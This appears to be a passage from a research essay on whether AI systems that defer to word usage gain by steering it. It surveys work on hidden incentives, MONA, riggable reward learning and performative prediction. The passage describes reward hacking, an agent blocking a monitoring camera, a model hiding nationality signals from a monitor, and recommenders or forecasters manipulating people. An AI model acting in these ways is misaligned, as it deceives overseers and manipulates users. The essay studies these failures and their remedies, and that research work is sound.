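The outer loop can select over a longer span than the inner learning. If several steps pass between rounds of copying, an agent's earlier moves take effect before the agents are compared. An agent inclined to cooperate has probably cooperated just before the final step, which raises its final reward by 1. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one.

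Population-based training led to cooperation even with an interval of one step, so a longer interval can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present and past moves. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so earns about 0, while a habitual defector earns about −1/2. Selection therefore favours the cooperator, even though either agent would have earned more at that moment by defecting.

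In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five agents all cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 because it cooperated the step before, and selection copies it once. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 and its copy earns 1/2. If we follow the rule further, both defectors soon earn −1/2 while the other three agents still earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators one by one. From the seventh step, all five cooperate again.

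Correlation can have this effect on a single agent as well. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates each action's reward. With zero discount, the estimate is the action's average past reward. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally picks at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move mainly gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In three of five runs, the two estimates stayed close and the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

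To get this result, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and had it begin as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 runs failed, counting the first five, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. So a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but the experiment shows little about how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice. The failures under population-based training are better evidence against relying on a myopic score, because those agents started from random policies.

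### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call *context swapping*. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy it has influenced before the next round. A learner that cooperates lowers its own reward, and the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place, so selection does not favor cooperators.

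Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both unit tests, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping was less effective in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

A company could do something similar with the word "harm" by rotating versions of its assistant among separate groups of speakers, so that each version encounters usage that another version has influenced. The separation would be imperfect, because the method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other, while groups that share a language do.

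### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to see whether the same thing could happen in a more realistic setting. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click. Showing an article type to a user always increases that user type's interest in it. How much the top article interests users of that type also affects how often they come back. In the "harm" example, these effects correspond to changes in how people speak and in who talks to the assistant.

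The simulation has these effects built in, so the recommender changes its users however it is trained. The experiment tests whether selection makes the change larger. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared plain training with population-based training, which selected learners by accuracy every ten steps.

Population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed the user base and users' interests faster, and it changed those interests more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps.

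Faster learning might explain some of this, since a better recommender shows people different articles, so the researchers also compared learners at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than plain training at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before selection can exploit this incentive. The pattern held for different simulation settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than people's interests did.

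Context swapping had no significant effect here on the size or speed of the change under population-based training, and it mainly made plain learners worse. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. Rotating versions of an assistant among groups of speakers could cause the same problem, because once the groups used "harm" differently, each version would have to relearn the word every time it moved.

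### Influence that pays at once

All these failures happen because credit for later steps enters training indirectly. A different objection is that influence can increase reward within a single step, so even a perfectly myopic learner would exert it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets more engagement now than honest news, but it also disillusions the user with the site, which lowers engagement later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a user who still trusts the site, while one that plans further ahead chooses news.

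A defender of the myopic view can reply that this recommender is not steering the user, because it gains nothing from the user's disillusionment. The click comes from the headline, and the change in the user is a side effect that makes later scores worse. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive for influence, because their definition covers any objective whose best policies all change how people's evaluations develop, compared with a system that does nothing. They acknowledge that definitions based on causal diagrams would exclude such side effects. The reply answers the charge of steering, but the defender has to concede that a myopic learner may change people a good deal.

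The reply fails if people give their verdicts after the assistant has influenced them. Suppose the assistant makes a cutting joke, says it was only friendly banter, and then asks whether the joke was harmful. If calling it banter makes the listener more lenient, the assistant benefits within the same step. Prediction has the same problem, because the trial-based method that Miller and colleagues describe scores each reading on what people say after hearing it. The method would therefore find the exaggerated optimum without any credit for later steps. The myopic view holds only if the verdicts come from people who have not yet heard what the assistant thinks of the case.

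Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual way of training language models from human feedback, where people compare answers they have just read. They argue that, unless developers take special measures, a model may learn to win the comparison by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, likewise holds that labels based on a single session favour immediate agreement and validation, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes.

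A longer horizon can fix some of this. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. But a recommender that looks further ahead might learn that making users addicted increases its reward, which a short-sighted one could not learn. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of models, that influence becomes optimal at long enough horizons if it leads to a higher average reward. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

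### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopia also has a cost in usefulness, since a learner that gets no credit for later results will not learn to plan for them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon and still get useful long-term behaviour. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. In MONA, the agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

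r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can thus learn to take steps that pay off much later, provided that the overseer can see why they are a good idea.

The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. For example, an assistant might first persuade people to use "harm" more narrowly and then do things they would previously have called harmful. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent would therefore gain nothing by trying to influence later verdicts, though it could still gain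 by misleading the overseer about its current action.

One of their experiments resembles the case of an assistant that influences the standard it has to meet. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends only on whether they are correct, not on whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected the learning in subtle ways.

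In a second experiment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its wording, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

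The third experiment was a grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden signals came back, this time in the tone of the summary. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. This condition is hard to meet with a deferential goal. If the company approves of the assistant's actions when people later decline to call them harm, approval depends on an outcome the assistant can influence. To meet the condition, an overseer would have to judge beforehand whether an action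 counts as harm as people use the word now.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user, so the joke passed off as banter would still be rewarded. A MONA agent may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe MONA as removing the incentive for multi-step hacks, even where the overseer could not detect them. But most of their team's work on overseeing strong AI systems is now on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge.

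In practice, a model trained to imitate the overseer would often supply the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid game. In the original data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of these results came from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so it is unclear whether longer training would make the agent more competent or bring the cheating back.

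## The view that a foresighted optimiser gains by changing usage

A myopic learner gets no credit for later verdicts, so it has no reason to change usage to influence them. A *foresighted optimiser* chooses its outputs partly for their effect on usage. Suppose a company tells such an assistant to do what people call fair. What people call fair depends partly on what the assistant says, so it can optimise usage along with its plans and wording.

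If the assistant persuades people to call more things fair and then does those things, it is doing what people call fair. It can do this without being hostile or misreading its instruction. A further rule against manipulating people may not help if "manipulate" also means whatever people call manipulation, because the assistant can then gain by narrowing the use of that word too.

### How long the horizon must be

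Some invented numbers show when steering pays. An assistant earns 6 points per period by serving the present meaning of "fair", and would earn 8 under a more lenient meaning. Changing the meaning takes the whole first period, which earns nothing. Over a horizon of H periods, the assistant earns 6H if it leaves the meaning alone and 8(H − 1) if it changes it. Steering wins when

8(H − 1) > 6H, which means H > 4.

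Over four periods, both policies earn 24. Over five, steering earns 32 and the other policy earns 30, and over ten they earn 72 and 60. If the assistant has no fixed horizon but discounts later periods, steering has the higher total when each period counts for more than three quarters as much as the one before.

The threshold is sensitive to the numbers. If the lenient meaning scored 6.5 points instead of 8, steering would need more than 13 periods to produce a net gain. If it scored 8 but the change took three periods, steering would need more than 12.

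The example assumes that each period's score is based on what the word means in that period. If every score were based on today's meaning, the assistant would gain nothing by persuading people to be lenient later, though fixing the meaning has its own drawbacks.

### A general result for rewards that change

Carroll and colleagues generalise this reasoning. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Their *dynamic-reward* model adds the person's cognitive state c, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what the agent does. The reward becomes R_c(s, a, s′), and an action can change c as well as s. For a deferential goal, c would be the current usage of the word.

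The agent in the invented example maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the sum of the rewards from every step, each as the person evaluates it at the time. They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time do this implicitly, because users click according to their preferences at the time.

Their main example is a user called Bob. In his natural state, he values being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and influence remains the better policy at every longer horizon.

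A second example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana, but an optimiser of real-time reward has the same incentive to act in both cases. Similarly, an assistant gains from a broader use of "fair" whether it caused the change with a good argument or with flattery.

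Theorem 1 in their paper gives a sufficient condition for influence to be optimal. It covers models with these features:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain result.
- The person has only two possible reward functions, the initial one and a changed one.
- The agent can reach a state where a particular action causes the change, and the change cannot happen otherwise.
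- The change is permanent.

If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that takes the shortest route to the change and then follows the better plan. The reward lost on the way is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds the loss. In the invented example, the average is 8 with the change and 6 without it, so the advantage of 2 per period makes up for the lost first period by the end of the fourth.

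The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone. The system still gains by influencing him, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for such a gain but not necessary.

The theorem matters for current proposals to train AI systems over longer periods. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should stop relying on immediate satisfaction and account for people's long-term well-being. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop, which would make influence part of what the system plans. Neither proposal has to reward steering, but either could if developers measure long-term success by what people say after the system has had months to influence it.

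### Learning a goal by choosing whom to ask

An assistant may not know at first what its goal word covers and may have to find out by asking people. If it is already pursuing the goal while it asks, it has an interest in the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied this problem with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier, so the banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1. What the child can do by choosing a parent depends on what the parents would say:

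| What the child expects | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will say "banker" or both will say "doctor", with equal chances | Uninfluenceable | None, because either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | It settles the goal if the parents disagree, but the odds of each goal stay equal |
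| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | It settles the goal completely |

A process for learning a goal is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the goal it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts the agent cannot change, so that the agent's actions affect only what it finds out. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as in the middle row. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world makes either goal the right one until the child picks a parent.

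In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever goal results. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But the penalty makes asking her the worse choice by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy takes a sure loss of this kind.

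Unriggable learning rules out such losses but still allows manipulation. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the goal favours white stays at one half, but the agent still reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

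Something similar could happen with a word. Suppose an assistant is randomly assigned to write either jokes or diets, and people are strict about whichever it gets. If the assistant can make them strict about the other one instead, its job becomes easier, even though people are strict about jokes exactly as often as before. A monitor that tracked only average strictness would not detect this change.

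Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on the career problem in a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting the money, because it could adopt the banker goal only by hearing her say it. It earned a reward of 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under that goal.

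When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two, and taking the money was worth 4.9. The agent earned −0.1 by the standard the mother would have set. An assistant that expects a strict answer about whether an act is fair has the same reason not to ask.

These problems apply to deferential goals because speakers can keep changing the goal while the assistant pursues it. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Letting speakers change the goal was one of the main reasons for deferring to usage.

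### Forecasts that earn more by being wrong

An AI that only makes predictions can also gain by changing the outcomes it predicts, if it maximises its expected score. Some researchers have proposed prediction-only systems, called oracle AIs, because they answer questions without pursuing goals in the world, which might seem safer.

A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The squared loss in the "harm" example, with its sign reversed, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the loss used to train language models to predict text.

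*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. Let p be the reported probability and f(p) the probability the forecaster believes is right once p has been reported. The report is honest if p = f(p). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the honest reports are exactly the performatively stable ones. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score. The paper proves that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the only honest report is not performatively optimal, even if the report has only a weak influence on the outcome. For a randomly drawn smooth f, under mild conditions, the performatively optimal report is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

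Two outcomes are enough to show why. Let G(p) be the score that forecasters expect when they honestly report a belief of p. For the squared loss, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at an even split and highest at certainty. The expected score of any report p is then

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p),

where G′ is the slope of G. At the best report the slope of this whole expression is zero, unless the report is 0% or 100%, and so

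p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The error on the left grows with the forecaster's influence, f′, and with G′, which measures how much the score improves when outcomes become more predictable. It shrinks as G″, the penalty for misreporting, grows. In the "harm" example with an influence strength of 0.2, where the best reading of jokes was 83.3%, G′ = 0.667 and G″ = 2. The formula gives an error of 0.067, which matches the earlier gap of almost seven points.

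Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for any number of outcomes. For the squared loss and two outcomes, the error cannot exceed half the influence strength, which is ten points here. In their simulations with two outcomes, the largest errors reached the bound whenever the influence strength was at most 0.5.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random linear responses. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. Because the responses were chosen this way, the result is evidence only that large errors are easy to produce.

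### Repairing the score

With two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a scoring rule in which G grows exponentially. For example, G(p) = e^(Kp) works because G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere. With K = 20 and an influence strength of 0.2, the error falls to one percentage point. The assistant would report 76.25% for jokes, and usage would be 75.25%.

The drawback is that penalties for misreporting become very uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport is penalised about 28 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, and about 22,000 times as heavily near 75% as near 25%. A model trained this way might judge jokes well but diets badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this problem, and that it gets exponentially worse as the tolerated error shrinks.

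With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to it. Suppose an assistant predicts whether a speaker who says "fair" means equal shares, shares according to need or shares according to contribution. The assistant may gain by exaggerating whichever sense is already common, and no proper scoring rule can fully prevent this. Splitting the task into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if one forecaster answers all three and its probabilities must add up to 100%, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper scoring rule.

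The impossibility applies to scores that compare a report with a single outcome. A company that collects several verdicts on the same case can do better, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show. They estimate the gap between the forecast and the actual distribution, and leave out the part of the loss that comes from disagreement. For a yes-or-no verdict, if a share p̂ of n speakers say "harm" and the forecast is q, the estimate is

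(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in the sample. If 8 of 10 speakers say "harm" and the forecast is 75%, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0178 = −0.0153. Although a squared gap can't be negative, the estimates average out to the true squared gap over many samples. The correction needs only two verdicts per case. Under this score, an honest report is optimal wherever one exists.

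When several forecasts would each prove accurate, honesty alone doesn't determine which one an AI gives. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. An exponential score that rises with the forecast probability is highest for the 90% forecast, so the AI would have a reason to cause the run even though its forecast was accurate. Boeken and colleagues' measure gives all three forecasts a score of zero, so the choice between them has to be made some other way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes leaving that choice to a separate part of the system that follows explicit, audited criteria.

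### Setting predictors against each other

Another approach is to ask for predictions that depend on what people decide to do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is honest, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

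A predictor could instead report both risks, 90% without care and 20% with it, and let the hospital choose, but it could then lower its loss by misreporting one of them. If it reports honestly, the hospital provides care, and the expected squared loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds care, so the false figure is never tested, and the expected loss on the accurate figure of 90% is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster with the same incentive, who predicts a terrible jam on a road that is hard to forecast so that everyone takes a more predictable one.

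Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors whose scores sum to zero. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome would raise every predictor's accuracy equally, so it wouldn't raise any predictor's score.

The same cancellation occurs in the "harm" example. Suppose two assistants share the influence equally and both give the stable reading of 75% for jokes. If one switches to 83.3%, usage rises to 75.8%. Both benefit equally from the more uniform verdicts, but the one that exaggerated is now 7.5 points off and the other is less than one point off, so the exaggerator does worse. In ordinary competition, where each of the two assistants minimises its own loss, the reading was 78.6%.

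Hudson proves that with this scoring, the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer in every equilibrium, and every predictor is honest about that action. The result depends on several conditions:

- All the predictors know the true probabilities.
- They make a prediction for each available action, and the list of actions is detailed enough to capture how their predictions affect the outcome.
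- The decision-maker commits to a suitable rule for combining conflicting predictions. For example, they might judge each action only by the most favourable prediction anyone makes about it.

Among scoring rules that treat all predictors, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the guarantee. Ordinary competition is therefore unlikely to produce honesty by accident.

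In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks so that they could learn from their effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the actions taken. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. In one version, the two competing predictions differed slightly, which suggests that the method can tolerate some disagreement about the facts.

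The condition on actions is hard to meet for word usage, because a public assistant affects speakers every time they read its answers, not through one decision as a hospital's predictor affects patients. A company could keep the predictors private, use them to predict how people would use "fair" after each of several possible public answers, and then choose which answer to publish. It would still have to decide which resulting usage it preferred, and it might prefer an easier meaning.

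### When steering fails to pay

The view depends on the system being able to change usage. If none of its actions can do so, it has no reason to steer usage, however far ahead it plans, and low performative power limits what a predictor can gain. Research on opinions suggests that AI systems have some influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months.

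*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) links a predictor's influence on people to its accuracy. In the experiment, 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. The AI followed a fixed policy and never learned. When it always predicted two boxes, people's behaviour changed and its accuracy rose significantly, but when it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about the same. A foresighted optimiser in the AI's place would have had a reason to predict two boxes, though the experiment concerned choices in a game, not the use of words.

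Steering also has to sacrifice little enough reward, and its effects have to last. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Their theorem doesn't apply, because influence no longer gives a higher average reward in the long run. If people gradually tired of a lenient use of "fair" after learning it, an assistant with a very long horizon might not teach it to them.

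Finally, the system has to expect steering to work. Suppose the assistant in the invented example gives its attempt only a probability p of success, and expects to go back to earning 6 per period if it fails. Steering then has the higher expected total only if

H > 1 + 3/p.

At even odds, the assistant needs more than 7 periods, and at one chance in ten it needs more than 31.

A system may also never learn to consider such gains at all. Selection can lead a predictor to act on them even if nobody trains it to, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Hudson lists three other ways this could happen:

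- The predictor searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- It learns from historical data to aim for accuracy, and carries that aim into a setting where it can affect the outcome.
- Its developers build it by some method other than gradient-based training.

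## The view that retraining can shift usage without any incentive

A foresighted optimiser changes usage because it gains by doing so, but retraining can also change usage when the learner has no incentive to change it. In the worked example, plain retraining of a myopic learner moved usage from 70% to 75%. On this view, the learner fits people's usage and people copy the learner's, and each reinforces the other, so usage can shift and then settle without anyone intending it.

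A stable point is weak evidence that a word has kept its original meaning, because it shows only that the assistant and its users agree. If speakers adopt whatever share the assistant announces, every reading is stable, including one that reverses the word's old use. How far usage moves therefore depends on what else keeps the word's use from changing, and two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

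### A part of usage that the assistant doesn't affect

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. On a video platform, for example, the stable signal might be a video's quality, while the platform's prediction adds watch time by making the video more prominent.

For a word, let s(x) be how far usage on case x would lean from an even split without the assistant, and f(x) how far the assistant's reading leans. With the assistant in use, usage leans by

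s(x) + εf(x).

The company fits each new reading to the usage that the last one produced, but adds a penalty of strength δ (delta) on readings far from an even split. If usage leans by u, the new reading a minimises

(a − u)² + δa²,

plus a disagreement term that no reading can change. The minimum is at a = u/(1 + δ), so the update is

fₖ₊₁(x) = [s(x) + εfₖ(x)]/(1 + δ),

and the reading that it leaves unchanged is

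f(x) = s(x)/(1 + δ − ε).

Each round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by ε/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any start if |ε| < 1 + δ. Without a penalty (δ = 0), this is the earlier requirement that influence be weak. With a large enough penalty, such as δ = 2ε, retraining converges however strong a positive influence is. Designers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from overfitting, but here the penalty damps the feedback.

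Suppose that 70% of speakers would call cruel jokes harm without the assistant's influence, and that ε is 1.5. Hardt's model sets no limits on outcomes, but a share of speakers must stay between 0% and 100%. With those limits, plain retraining ends with everyone calling the jokes harm if the assistant's first reading is above 10%, and with no one calling them harm if it is below. With δ = 3, retraining always ends with the assistant's reading at 58% and actual usage at 82%, whatever the first reading was. The assistant correctly reads usage as leaning towards "harm" but underestimates how far, and usage has still moved from 70%.

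Hardt says that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size, so it preserves only the ranking of alternatives. That is enough for a platform that only has to put the best video first. If the company needs only to rank acts by harmfulness, it can rescale its readings to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that retraining with this rescaling also recovers the direction under any positive influence that is the same for all cases, though slowly when the influence is strong.

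An assistant that has to decide whether an act counts as harm needs more than a ranking of acts. At ε = 0.9 with no penalty, every lean becomes ten times as large, so an act that 52% of speakers would have called harm ends up at 70%, and one at 51% ends up at 60%. The ranking stays the same, but near-even splits become clear majorities.

### When influence differs between cases

People probably have firmer views on whether a broken arm is harm than on whether a strict diet is. If so, the assistant influences usage more in some cases than in others, and Hardt's formula for the unpenalised stable point becomes s(x)/(1 − ε(x)), where the scaling factor 1/(1 − ε(x)) varies from case to case.

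Suppose 60% of speakers would call cruel jokes "harm" and 56% would say the same of humiliating remarks. If ε is 0.2 for jokes and 0.8 for remarks, the stable figures are 62.5% and 80%, so remarks now rank above jokes. The stable point can even have the opposite sign from the signal when ε(x) is above 1. The reversed ranking is the more realistic danger, because plain retraining moves away from a stable point with the wrong sign, and a penalty strong enough to make retraining converge also restores the right sign.

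Retraining can also turn a minority use into a majority use under weak influence, if readings of one case affect usage in another. Hardt's more general equations allow this. Suppose the assistant's reading of jokes settles at 75%, and hearing it makes people use "harm" more freely about diets. If 45% would call diets harm without the assistant's influence, the influence within each case is 0.2, and the spillover from jokes is 0.3, then retraining settles at 53% for diets. Hardt's guarantee about direction under mixed influence assumes that the signal doesn't mix with other patterns in this way.

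### Selection by users whose preferences drift

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which people choose among a model's outputs. Each round has three steps:

- The model generates several candidates and users pick one, favouring candidates that match their preferences.
- The company trains the next model on the picks, with or without outside data.
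- Users' preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

Suppose an assistant explains "fair" as either equal shares or shares according to need, and equal shares starts with 52% of both the outputs and people's preferences. If users choose from very many candidates, each round multiplies the ratio of equal shares to need by e^(τg), where g is how much better equal shares matches current preferences and τ (tau) is how selective users are. With τ = 5 and preferences that fully catch up with the outputs each round, equal shares rises from 52% to 57%, 73% and then 96%. If need had started at 52%, it would have risen to 96% instead.

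Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that without outside data, any single output can be an end state, with preferences aligned to it. They also prove that an output with a large enough head start takes over, but their conditions require it to already make up more than three quarters of all output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover nearly even starts.

They prove that with enough outside data, there is only one equilibrium, and the system reaches it from any start. In the "fair" example, 90% of the training data might come from speakers the assistant doesn't affect, 40% of whom mean equal shares. The equal-shares reading would then settle at about 37%, whichever reading was ahead at the start.

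Their experiments used an image generator and a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further. When the user initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. When the user initially preferred cats, the generator shifted to cats instead. In both cases, the classes stayed close to equal when 90% of the training data were real photographs.

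These runs are better evidence for lock-in through selection than through changing preferences. The simulated preferences entirely favoured the eventual winner from the start and moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round. A user with fixed preferences would have pushed the generator in the same direction. The theorem about outside data also doesn't cover the experiment. At the selectivity used, its condition allows less than one part in a billion of the training data to come from users' picks, compared with 10% in the runs. Wei and colleagues note that their constants are worst-case, and the runs suggest that much less outside data is enough.

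Even a single equilibrium may differ from the original usage, because the equilibrium depends on which outside data the company chooses. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues selected the real photographs so that four classes would each keep at least 8% of the output. They succeeded with 33% real data, whereas an equal mix of classes failed with 50%. A company could likewise choose its data to preserve a rare sense of "fair", or to promote a sense that it prefers.

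### Why the two results differ

In Hardt's model, the signal from outside the loop enters the data every round, whereas Wei and colleagues find lock-in when nothing from outside enters. When either paper changes that assumption, the two reach similar results. Hardt also considers a language model trained on real text mixed with its own output. The model stays where it started if all the data is its own output, but if 10% of each round's data is real text, the gap between the model and the real text falls to about a third of its original size after ten rounds.

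*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) likewise mixes data that respond to the model with outside data that don't. The larger the share of outside data, the more strongly the model can influence usage before retraining fails to keep up with the stable point. If half the data came from outside, the limit on ε for "harm" would double from 1 to 2. But if outside usage changes quickly, the stable point keeps moving and retraining lags behind.

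The other difference is that Hardt's company fits average usage, so a small lead stays small unless influence is strong. In the model of Wei and colleagues, selection compounds a small lead. Training on people's verdicts about acts is closer to Hardt's model, while training on the answers users liked best is closer to Wei and colleagues'.

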